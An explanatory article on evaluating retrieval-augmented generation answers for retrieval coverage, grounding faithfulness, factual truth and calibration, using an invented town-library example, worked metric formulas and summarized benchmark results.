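# Retrieval Coverage, Grounding Faithfulness, Factual Truth and Calibration in Evaluating Language-Model Outputs

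## Four questions to ask about one answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a search system and a large language model (LLM). The search system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and the model reads those passages and writes an answer.

The search is there because a language model alone can draw only on its training, which ended on some past date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as "frozen snapshots of world knowledge". They contain nothing that appeared after their training data was collected, and they often lack private or obscure information too. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone.

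An answer from a RAG system can go wrong in four ways. The model may not receive the evidence that the question calls for, which is a failure of retrieval coverage. It may make claims that the evidence does not support, which is a failure of support (also known as grounding faithfulness). Its claims may be untrue, which is a failure of truth (or factuality). Its stated confidence may not match how often it is right, which is a failure of calibration. Even a single sentence can fail in one of these ways and not in the others.

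### From question to cited answer

The operator of a RAG system prepares the document collection before users ask questions. Software converts each document to plain text and splits it into passages. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest passages of 300 to 500 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The software then indexes the passages. Many systems index them both by exact words, which helps with names and numbers, and by meaning, so that a search for "opening times" also finds "hours".

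The system turns a question into one or more search queries, pulls candidate passages from the index and re-orders them with a slower, more accurate ranking model. In van Duijn and colleagues' sample program, the search fetches 200 candidates and passes the best eight to the language model. The context is the retrieved text that the language model receives with the question. A passage ranked ninth is in the collection but not in the context, so the language model cannot use it.

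The model then writes the answer, usually under instructions to add citations, markers that point to the passage behind each statement. Whether the model relied on the passage it cites is a separate question, called source use. If the evidence is weak, the model can abstain (decline to answer) or ask the user for clarification. It can also abstain on part of a question and answer the rest. A system's answer rate is the share of questions it answers instead of abstaining.

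The last question is about the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three places to look for it: the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens it writes, a statement in words such as "I am 80% sure", and behavior such as hedging or refusing. Users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model reasons, answers, and then states a number between 0 and 1 as its estimate of the chance that the answer is correct.

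Not every system follows this sequence. *ITER* (2026), a study of retrieval for search agents, notes that early RAG systems typically search once per question. This is one-shot retrieval, and any evidence the search misses stays missing from the context. A search agent is a model that can keep searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes how the agent issues a query, assesses the results and uses them to refine the next query. "Deep research" agents repeat this over many steps and finish with a report. An agent's context builds up over the whole run, so a later query may find evidence that the first one missed.

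Some systems search only when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. If the model is overconfident, the system skips necessary searches, so poor calibration reduces retrieval coverage.

Retrieval can also happen after the model has written a response. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) mentions systems that look for supporting evidence at that point. A passage found this way may support the answer, but the model cannot have relied on it in writing the first draft. A model may also answer with no retrieval at all, which is called the "closed-book" setting. Retrieval coverage and support cannot be assessed in that setting because there is no context, but truth and calibration still apply.

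### The library example

In an invented example, someone asks the assistant on a town's website when the town library closes on Fridays and whether it charges for late returns. The system searches once and gives the model only an outdated page of library hours, which lists the Friday closing time as 6 pm. Nothing on the page shows that it is outdated, and it doesn't mention fees.

The model answers, "6 pm, and late returns are free." It cites the hours page for the closing time and nothing for the fees, and it states 90% confidence in each claim. The library now closes at 5 pm on Fridays, but late returns are free.

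Half of the answer is right, but the cited half is wrong. A reader who trusted the cited half and doubted the other would arrive at half past five to find the door locked, and would bring money for a fine that does not exist.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The library answer is false as a single statement because half of it is false, but that verdict ignores the half that is right. Evaluators therefore often split an answer into claims, each of which is one checkable statement. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) count only statements that someone could objectively verify as true or false from empirical evidence. They would exclude "The library is a lovely place to spend an afternoon."

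*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the usual steps. For each sentence, a model finds the part that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites that part so that it makes sense on its own, and splits the result into minimal factual units. The library answer yields two:

- The town library closes at 6 pm on Fridays (the closing-time claim).
- The town library charges nothing for late returns (the fee claim).

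The rewriting step can change a claim's meaning. If it drops "on Fridays", a checker may find Monday's hours and judge a claim that the model never made. Metropolitansky and Larson give a similar example, in which a speaker on a podcast about electric vehicles supports government regulation, and the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations". A checker that finds him opposing regulation in another field would mark the claim false. The two propose treating missing context as a fault when restoring it would change the verdict.

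It is also unclear how finely to split an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides naturally into one claim per state, can be split further, down to "California exists". The choice affects any score that reports a share of claims. One of the two library claims is true, so the score is one half. Counting "the town has a library" as a third claim raises it to two thirds, although the answer is the same.

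Some evaluations judge whole sentences instead, including the RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation exercise under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors compare each sentence with a document it cites and mark full, partial or no support. The library answer would get "partial support", which is accurate but doesn't show which half is supported.

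### Entailment and automatic judges

To decide whether the context supports a claim, evaluators ask whether the context entails it. Entailment in this field is looser than in logic. A text entails a claim if a person reading the text would normally conclude that the claim is most likely true. The claim need not entail the text in return. "The library closes at 6 pm on Fridays" entails that the library is open at 5 pm on Fridays, but knowing that it is open at 5 pm isn't enough to work out when it closes.

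Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. An evaluator puts "According to" and the source in front of the claim, then asks whether an ordinary hearer would agree. A hearer would agree with "According to the hours page, the library closes at 6 pm on Fridays." They would not agree with "According to the hours page, late returns are free," because the page has nothing about late fees, even though it doesn't contradict the claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the source itself is right.

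Because human labelling is slow, many evaluations use an automatic judge, a model that labels answers, claims or contexts in place of a person. Some judges are general-purpose language models following written instructions, and others are much smaller models trained only on entailment. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a judge of the second kind, which takes a claim and a passage of source text and returns three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither.

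Either kind of judge is a model and can be wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that language models used as judges may favor their own outputs and may hallucinate. A label from an automatic judge is best treated as an estimate and checked against human labels.

### What each property compares

| Property | What it compares | Unit | In the library example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval coverage | Context with information need | A question | Nothing on fees reached the model |
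| Support | Claim with context | A claim | Closing-time claim: yes. Fee claim: no |
| Truth | Claim with the world | A claim | Closing-time claim: no. Fee claim: yes |
| Calibration | Confidence with correctness | A collection of answers | One answer cannot settle it |

**Retrieval coverage** is the share of the information needed to answer a question that is present in the context. To measure it, an evaluator can list the pieces of information, called nuggets, that a complete answer should contain. The library question has two nuggets, and the one about fees is clearly missing from the context.

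The closing time is harder to score because the page gives the wrong hour. An evaluator might count the nugget as present if it is defined as "the Friday closing time", but it is absent if defined as "closes at 5 pm on Fridays". Under the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), context is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer, whether or not that answer is true, so the old page would pass for the closing time. None of this involves the model's answer, so an evaluator can score coverage before the model writes anything, and can still score it if the model abstains.

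**Support** holds when the context entails the claim, even if the library's actual hours are different. **Truth** is agreement between the claim and the world at the time the question is about. The time matters because the library presumably did close at 6 pm when somebody wrote the page. The library answer contains one claim that is true but not grounded in the retrieved text, and one that is grounded but false. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2026) points out that both combinations are possible.

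The word "hallucination" blurs this difference. Fadeeva and colleagues note that some researchers apply it to any content the retrieved text does not support, which here means the fee claim. They themselves reserve it for false content, which here means the closing-time claim. Readers can learn very little from a hallucination rate until the people who measured it explain which of the two they counted.

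**Calibration** is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, measured over many answers. When a well-calibrated model makes claims with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this a "population-level property". *On Individual Risk* (2014), which discusses what probabilities mean for single cases, uses "groupist" for the share of events that a forecaster's average probability should match.

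The mistake about the closing time in the library answer is compatible with both good and bad calibration. The model stated 90% confidence in two claims and was right about one, but two claims are too few to show overconfidence. Either none, half or all of them can be right, so no pair could match 90% exactly. That would take at least ten claims. Even if a model's 90% claims are right nine times in ten and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one claim wrong in 18% of pairs.

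Confidence near 0% or 100% is an exception. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines calibration by requiring the stated probabilities in a set to add up to the number of events that occur, and notes that a set of one can come close to meeting this requirement when the prediction is near 0 or 1. So a model that stated 100% confidence in "6 pm" would have shown a calibration fault with that single claim.

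Good calibration would not have helped the person at the library door much either. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, but readers can't use its confidence scores to tell which answers to doubt. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. In the library answer, the true claim and the false one both have 90% confidence.

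Measuring calibration also requires marking every claim correct or incorrect, and it is easy to check the claims against the context instead of the facts. An automatic judge that does this passes the false closing-time claim and fails the true fee claim. Half the claims are still marked correct, so the calibration figure doesn't change.

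## Retrieval coverage: did the needed evidence reach the model?

Someone asked the library assistant about the library, and its search returned a page about the library that contained no information on late fees. Whether the search succeeded depends on which of four tests an evaluator applies.

### Four tests for the same search

The oldest test is topical relevance, meaning whether the document is about the subject of the question. The hours page passes. Ten copies of it would also pass, because evaluators traditionally judge relevance one document at a time.

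A quick alternative is to search the context for the exact string of the correct answer, but this can pass contexts that lack the evidence and fail contexts that contain it. The old page has the wrong closing time for Fridays, but it would pass if it gave 5 pm as the closing time on Saturdays. A current page that gives the Friday closing time as "17:00" would fail.

Counting nuggets shows how much of a complete answer the context contains. The old page contains one of the library question's two nuggets, or neither if the evaluator requires the correct hour.

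Sufficiency is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the context as a whole is enough for a definite answer. The context is insufficient for the full library question because the fees are missing, even though the old page would be sufficient for the closing time alone.

Some relevance scales partly resemble nugget counting. Upadhyay and colleagues describe how, at TREC 2025, language models drafted a list of sub-narratives (separate aspects) for each long question, and people reviewed and edited the list. Assessors then graded each document by how many sub-narratives it answered, with the top grade for four or more. But each grade applies to a single document, so two documents with the top grade may answer the same four sub-narratives and leave the rest of the question unanswered.

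### Subtopic recall and α-nDCG

Two common measures score the retrieved documents as a group. Subtopic recall is the share of the needed nuggets that appear anywhere in the first k documents:

subtopic recall at k = distinct nuggets in the first k documents ÷ nuggets needed

It ignores order and repetition. The other measure, α-nDCG, takes both into account. The name is short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, with α as the penalty for repetition. An evaluator computes it in three steps:

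1. Give each document points for the nuggets it contains. A nugget is worth (1 − α)^r points, where r is the number of higher-ranked documents that also contain it. With α at its usual value of 0.5, a nugget is worth 1 point the first time, 1/2 the second time and 1/4 the third.
2. Divide each document's points by log2(rank + 1), so that documents further down count for less, and add up the results.
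3. Divide that total by the total for the best possible ranking of the same collection. The score then lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a visitor asks the town's assistant four things: when the library closes on Fridays (A), whether it charges for late returns (B), how long loans last (C) and who may join (D). Each relevant document in the collection contains exactly one of these nuggets, and the context has room for five documents.

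| Nuggets in the five documents, in rank order | Relevant documents | Subtopic recall | α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 5 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 5 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| A, B, C, A, A | 5 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| A, B, C, D, A | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four searches are perfect if relevance is the only test, including the one that found the Friday closing time five times. The middle rows have the same subtopic recall because they contain the same nuggets, but α-nDCG is higher when the new information comes early. In the top row, α-nDCG is 0.55 although the context contains only a quarter of the nuggets, so the score can't be read as the share of nuggets found.

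In real collections too, relevance can stay about the same while coverage falls. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) adapts seven existing collections, with 334 questions in all, to measure coverage. One is NeuCLIR 2024, a TREC collection in which systems write English reports from Chinese, Persian and Russian news. When a second model re-ordered the results of a strong search, ordinary nDCG, which does not penalize repetition, changed little (0.819 to 0.821), but subtopic recall fell from 0.836 to 0.786.

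A search can also miss most of the relevant documents and still find most of the needed facts. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that found only 12% of the documents the track counted as relevant but had a "nugget gain" of 0.910. This measure gives full weight to vital nuggets, which a good answer must contain, and half weight to "okay" nuggets, which are useful but not essential. The two figures cover different numbers of questions (82 and 25), but they don't conflict, because a search needs to find only a few documents when many repeat the same facts.

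Ordinary search models tend to return repetitive results because of their training. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search for Coverage* that these models represent texts as points in space, and that training on relevance pulls a question and its relevant documents into one narrow region. The documents nearest the question then often contain the same facts. The researchers trained their own model, CoveR, on examples in which the better document answered more of a question's sub-questions. CoveR improved nugget coverage by 10% over strong comparable models with no loss of relevance.

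### What the collection lacks and what the search missed

The library assistant received no page on late fees. If the town's website has such a page, a better search would find it. If the town never published one, improving the search won't help, and someone has to write the page.

Coverage scores often cannot distinguish these situations. α-nDCG compares a ranking with the best one the collection allows, so it does not reflect gaps in the collection. If the town has published nothing on fees, loans or membership, five documents about the closing time are the best possible ranking, and the score in the top row of the table rises from 0.55 to 1.

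Subtopic recall has a similar weakness when the list of nuggets comes from the search results. Samuel and colleagues note that assessors for NeuCLIR 2024 and RAGTIME, a TREC collection from 2025, took the nuggets from a pool of documents that participants had submitted. A fact that appears in none of those documents is left off the list, so no system loses points for missing it. To find gaps in a collection, an evaluator needs a list based on the question rather than the documents.

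Losses within the search itself are easier to locate. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) used 56 questions from TREC's 2024 RAG track. For each question, a word-matching search supplied a fixed pool of 100 documents, from which various methods chose ten. A method that could see the nugget labels reached a subtopic recall of 0.858 with five documents and gained nothing from five more, so the pool contained no more nuggets. The paper's own method, which has to predict which documents answer which parts of a question, reached 0.770.

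On average, of every 100 needed nuggets, about 14 were not in the pool, 9 were in the pool but not in the ten chosen documents, and 77 reached the context. The experiment cannot show whether the missing 14 were elsewhere in the collection.

### Sufficient context

Nugget lists take work to write, and none is ready for a question that a user has just typed. The sufficiency test of Joren and colleagues needs only the question and the context. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so if the question asks where someone was born, A′ has to be a place.

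Sufficiency differs from entailment, where an evaluator starts with a particular answer and checks whether the context supports it. Sufficiency requires only that some answer exist, and the definition deliberately allows that answer to be wrong. Joren and colleagues want systems to be able to use the test when deciding whether to answer, without being given the correct answer. They also want results that hold up when a benchmark's reference answers contain mistakes.

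The definition gets harder to apply when the answer depends on several facts or when a name is ambiguous:

- **Multi-hop facts.** "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A model may combine facts from the context but may not invent the link between them.
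- **Ambiguous questions.** Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because the context separates the two people and has an answer for each.
- **Ambiguous contexts.** "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient.

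The verdict on Ali is strict. Most people would take "Paris" to mean the French capital, and "Ali lives in France" would probably pass under the everyday standard of entailment, which only requires a claim to be most likely true. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree about a case like this.

Contradictory information also makes a context insufficient. Suppose the library search finds both the current hours page and the old one, and neither has a date. One gives a closing time of 5 pm, the other gives 6 pm, and nothing in the context shows which is right. The context was sufficient when it contained only the wrong page, but adding the right page makes it insufficient.

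Joren and colleagues tested several ways to label contexts automatically as sufficient or insufficient, using 115 difficult cases that people had already labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched the human label in 93% of cases when its instructions included one worked example, and in 87% without the example. With so few cases, the 93% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Checking whether the context contained the correct answer string matched the human label in 81% of cases. This method missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts, and 13% of the contexts it accepted were insufficient.

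The same judge, Gemini, exposed gaps in benchmarks used to test RAG systems. Musique supplies passages with its questions, each of which requires two to four linked facts. Gemini labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions sampled.

Leading 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. In other cases, the model filled gaps in the context with its parametric knowledge, which hid the retrieval failure. Newer models may score higher or lower.

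A system that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would therefore withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They used both in a logistic regression to predict whether the answer would be wrong, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and the questions. For Google's Gemma 2 27B on Musique, however, adding the sufficiency label brought no improvement.

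This experiment used a cheaper judge, which processed the context in 1,600-token chunks and labeled the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was. This method can miss sufficient context when a multi-hop answer depends on facts in different chunks.

### Does better retrieval coverage lead to more complete answers?

Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested this on NeuCLIR 2024 and RAG 2024. They ran each of five search methods alone and with each of two re-ranking models, which gave 15 retrieval stacks. Each stack supplied documents to four text pipelines built on the same Llama language model. Two were versions of GPT-Researcher, one searching only with the user's question and the other adding two queries of its own. The third, Bullet List, writes ten queries and extracts facts from the top five documents for each. The fourth, LangGraph, checks its results for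 gaps and searches again. Because LangGraph takes a lot of compute to run, they tested it only on NeuCLIR.

The team measured answer coverage as the share of nuggets that an answer states with a citation to a document containing them. The table gives the correlation between this share and the α-nDCG of the top 20 documents. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Each data point is one question answered with one stack in the "by question" columns, and one stack's average over all questions in the "by stack" columns.

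| Pipeline | NeuCLIR, by question | NeuCLIR, by stack | RAG 2024, by question | RAG 2024, by stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.33 | 0.29 | not run | not run |

Every correlation is positive, but many are weak. With only 15 stacks, a "by stack" correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance, and four of the seven are below that. The "by question" correlations use more data, but they mix easy and hard questions. If some questions are easy both to find evidence for and to answer, that alone will produce a correlation.

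The case for measuring coverage instead of relevance is strongest for individual questions on NeuCLIR, which asks for detailed reports. For these questions, the correlation between relevance and answer coverage was between −0.02 and 0.14, depending on the pipeline. On the shorter questions of RAG 2024, it was 0.29 to 0.35, not far behind α-nDCG. In comparisons of stack averages, relevance sometimes did slightly better, with 0.85 against 0.81 for one-query GPT-Researcher on NeuCLIR. A developer who is only choosing a search engine for a simple pipeline may not need nugget labels.

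Pipelines that write their own queries weaken the link because the retrieval score no longer covers everything the model reads. The score for each stack is based on the documents it returned for the original question. One-query GPT-Researcher uses those documents, but LangGraph also uses the results of later queries, which it generates to fill gaps in the earlier results. The low correlation for LangGraph therefore does not show that its answers depend less on evidence. Testing that would require scoring the context that built up over the whole run. The extra searching also did not produce clearly better answers. On NeuCLIR, LangGraph's answers contained 49–57% of the nuggets, and Bullet List's contained 57–64%.

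The labels behind these scores are also imperfect. RAG 2024 had no record of which documents contained which nuggets, so the team used a Llama model to label them. When they checked its labels against human judgments, people had marked as relevant 69% of the documents in which Llama found a nugget (precision), and Llama had found a nugget in 90% of the documents that people marked as relevant (recall). But those people were judging whole documents, so the check does not measure how often Llama was right about a particular nugget. Samuel and colleagues attribute the lower precision to this mismatch. They also acknowledge a risk of circularity, because models from the same family labelled the nuggets and wrote the answers.

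*CoverageBench* includes a more direct check using RAGTIME. Llama found 72% of the links between documents and nuggets that human annotations implied. Samuel and colleagues examined 60 of the links it missed and found that only 17 were genuine, so the human annotations were imperfect too.

### How much of the evidence reaches the answer?

The transfer rate, as Tu and colleagues define it, is the share of nuggets in the context that reach the answer:

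transfer rate = nuggets in the context that the answer states ÷ nuggets in the context

If the context contains three of the four library nuggets and the answer states one of them, retrieval coverage is 0.75, the transfer rate is one third and answer coverage is 0.25. Most of the loss came after the search, since retrieval missed one nugget and the model omitted two. A reader who saw only the answer might conclude that the search was poor.

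Tu and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, ten documents for each of 54 questions from RAG 2024 and varied only how they chose the documents. They averaged the results over the questions.

| How the team chose the ten documents | Retrieval coverage | Transfer rate | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search model's ranking | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| Predicted coverage | 0.799 | 0.326 | 0.266 |
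| Known nugget labels | 0.888 | 0.275 | 0.247 |

Using the known labels put far more of the needed nuggets into the context, a gain well beyond chance, but the answers were no more complete. After accounting for the number of comparisons, the differences in transfer rate and answer coverage could be due to chance.

A transfer rate near 0.30 is a result for one small model, not a general limit, and it can rise without a new search. Tu and colleagues asked the model to criticize its first answer, name the documents it had underused and rewrite the answer using the same ten documents. Two rounds of this raised the transfer rate from 0.326 to 0.391. Asking for 18 sentences instead of 12 in the first answer made no difference, so length alone does not explain the gain.

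The TREC results also show evidence being lost between the search and the answer. The 2026 run by Irankhah and colleagues had a nugget gain of 0.910 for retrieval, but its answers covered 46% of vital nuggets and 48% of all nuggets. The retrieval and answer scores are not directly comparable. The retrieval score gives okay nuggets half weight, and the answer-writing model drew on only the top 40 documents, while the submitted search results averaged more than 57. Still, those differences alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

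Even the best systems leave out a lot of vital information. At TREC 2025, which limited answers to 400 words, human assessors checked a set of submissions on 22 questions. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best submission fully stated 39% of the vital nuggets. It covered 70% of the sub-narratives, a more generous measure because a sub-narrative counts as covered if the answer fully states just one of its nuggets. When a language model checked the answers instead, the same submission scored 48% and 76%.

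The 2026 track allowed 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all participants on 25 questions. When people wrote the nuggets, the median coverage of vital nuggets was 49% and the maximum was 73%. The median fell to 16% when a model generated the nuggets for the same questions. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers against both lists, so the fall comes from the lists. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what wrote the nuggets and how detailed they were.

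An answer can score badly even when retrieval isn't the cause, as happened with one of Zendel and colleagues' own systems. For a question about the rules on using AI in hiring, the system ran 12 searches and wrote a 922-word draft. In a review step, the model was then instructed to add a citation to the opening sentence. It returned only the corrected 21-word sentence, which the software accepted as the full report. The report's nugget coverage was zero, but the team traced the failure to the revision, not the search.

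A model can have a high transfer rate without using the retrieved context, because a nugget counts as transferred whenever it is in both the context and the answer. The library assistant said that late returns are free without having any page on fees. If the search had found a page that said this, the same answer would have counted as a successful transfer, even if the model had ignored the page. To check whether the model used the page, an evaluator would have to withhold it and ask again.

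## Grounding faithfulness: does the context support the answer?

The library answer is easy to check for support because the hours page entails the closing-time claim and contains nothing about fees. But real answers also combine passages, reword them and draw small inferences, so careful evaluators can disagree unless they share a definition of support.

### Attribution to identified sources

The "According to" test comes from a framework that Rashkin and colleagues call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence is attributable if four conditions hold:

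1. The system supplies the sentence together with specific parts of a document collection as its sources.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in the conversation where it appears.
3. Its meaning, written out in full, is a statement that makes sense on its own once the reader knows the date.
4. A typical hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that the full statement holds "according to" those sources.

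The date in the third condition matters for sentences whose meaning depends on when someone says them, such as Rashkin and colleagues' example "George Harrison died over 15 years ago."

The fourth condition requires the sources to support all the information in the output, so annotators rejected output that changed slight details, left out important context or used misleading wording. Before seeing the source for a sentence, they also had to decide whether the sentence was clear, because readers who have seen the source tend to fill in whatever an unclear sentence omits.

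The "identified sources" can be the whole context or only the passages that the answer cites. If the context had also contained a page about parking, and the assistant had cited that page for the closing time, the whole context would support the claim but the cited passage would not.

### From claims to a score

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, turned support into a score that needs no reference answer. Ragas is an open-source tool for evaluating RAG systems, and it computes the score in three steps:

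1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into short statements.
2. The model compares each statement with the context, gives a brief reason and answers yes or no to whether the context supports it.
3. The software divides the number of supported statements by the total.

faithfulness = statements that the context supports ÷ all statements in the answer

The library answer scores 0.5. Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation still gives this formula in 2026, although users can now run the second step with a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations. In its worked example, the context describes Albert Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" also scores 0.5, because the context supports the country but not the date.

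Other current tools use the same name for different measurements. LlamaIndex's *Faithfulness* evaluator judges whether the contexts support the response as a whole. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* grades the latest response on a five-level scale from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". Mastra's judge can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the tool reports the share of claims that the context supports.

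Es and colleagues tested the Ragas faithfulness score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page's introduction and one without any context, and annotators chose the more faithful of the two. The Ragas score was higher for the answer they chose 95% of the time. When ChatGPT was asked to rate the answers from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the annotators' choices 72% of the time. The test was fairly easy, since an answer written without the page is likely to differ from it in several places.

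Later checks compared the scores of individual answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers, and their scores correlated at 0.96. Ragas scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, correlated with each expert's at above 0.77. The average Ragas score was slightly higher, at 0.764 compared with the experts' 0.745 and 0.701.

Average faithfulness scores can hide larger errors on single answers. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of Ragas for the R programming language, reports three experiments with 30 questions each. In each experiment, the average faithfulness score was within 0.09 of the human average. The typical gap on a single question was between 0.06 and 0.16, but some scores were too high and others too low, so the errors partly canceled out in the average. These scores are safer for summarizing many answers than for judging one.

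### Citation recall and precision

A system that adds citations needs a second pair of measures, because readers check a claim against the cited passage, not everything the model received. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard formulas in a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and uses an entailment model to test whether a piece of text entails it.

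**Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's score is the average over its statements.

**Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant", and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the statement but the statement's other citations together do. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

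The library answer is a single sentence with one citation. The cited hours page entails only half of the sentence, so recall and precision are both 0. If an evaluator splits the sentence into its two claims, the closing-time claim has a recall of 1 and the fee claim, which has no citation, has a recall of 0. Recall for the whole answer rises to 0.5 and precision to 1, although the answer and its citation have not changed.

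Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the precision rule can also classify a citation as irrelevant when it supports part of a sentence. Suppose a corrected answer reads "The library closes at 5 pm on Fridays and late returns are free", and cites both a current hours page and a leaflet that contains both facts. The hours page supports only the closing time, while the leaflet entails the full sentence on its own, so the rule classifies the hours page as irrelevant.

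High citation scores do not guarantee a good answer. A system can copy the top search result, cite it and earn almost perfect scores, so ALCE measures fluency and correctness separately. In 2023, about half of the output from ChatGPT and GPT-4 on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, lacked full support from its citations.

Researchers still use these formulas. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision for Llama 3.1 70B. When a smaller specialized model added citations to the same answers instead, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%. The F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, are nearly identical (59.7 and 59.8), but the first result is more useful to someone who has to verify every sentence, and the second to someone who follows only a few links.

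*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) scores citations claim by claim instead of sentence by sentence and extends the method to audio and video. None of these scores shows whether the model relied on the passage it cited.

### Cases that test the definition

Some claims need two passages to support them. For example, one passage may say that all county libraries close at 5 pm on Fridays, and another that the town library is a county library. Neither entails that the town library closes at 5 pm on Fridays, but together they do. ALCE accepts the claim because it checks it against the cited passages joined together, and it gives both citations full precision because removing either one breaks the entailment. A judge that reads one passage at a time would reject the claim.

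An evaluator checking whether the context supports an answer has to decide how much background knowledge an ordinary hearer may use. If the context says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released an album in November 1968, Rashkin and colleagues accept the inference that he was 25 at the time. They treat it as harder to infer the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy from three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The times add up to 558 minutes, but calling this the length of the trilogy also requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy.

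Automatic judges may classify claims as supported or unsupported in unexpected ways. Mohammadi (2026) found in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* that Ragas counted arithmetic on figures from the context as unsupported.

A paraphrase is harmless if it keeps the meaning of the source, but a small change in wording can make it claim more. For example, if a page says that the library "usually" closes at 6 pm, an answer that drops "usually" makes a stronger claim than the page supports.

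Mohammadi's small pilot suggests that this error can persist after more obvious ones are gone. Two models received reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

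Most of the remaining failures were claims stated more strongly than the context supported, such as "most programmes require 6.5" becoming "the score needed is 6.5". As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged them in 17% of the same Haiku answers and 19% of Llama's. Neither judge is fully reliable, since they matched Mohammadi's own labels on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts.

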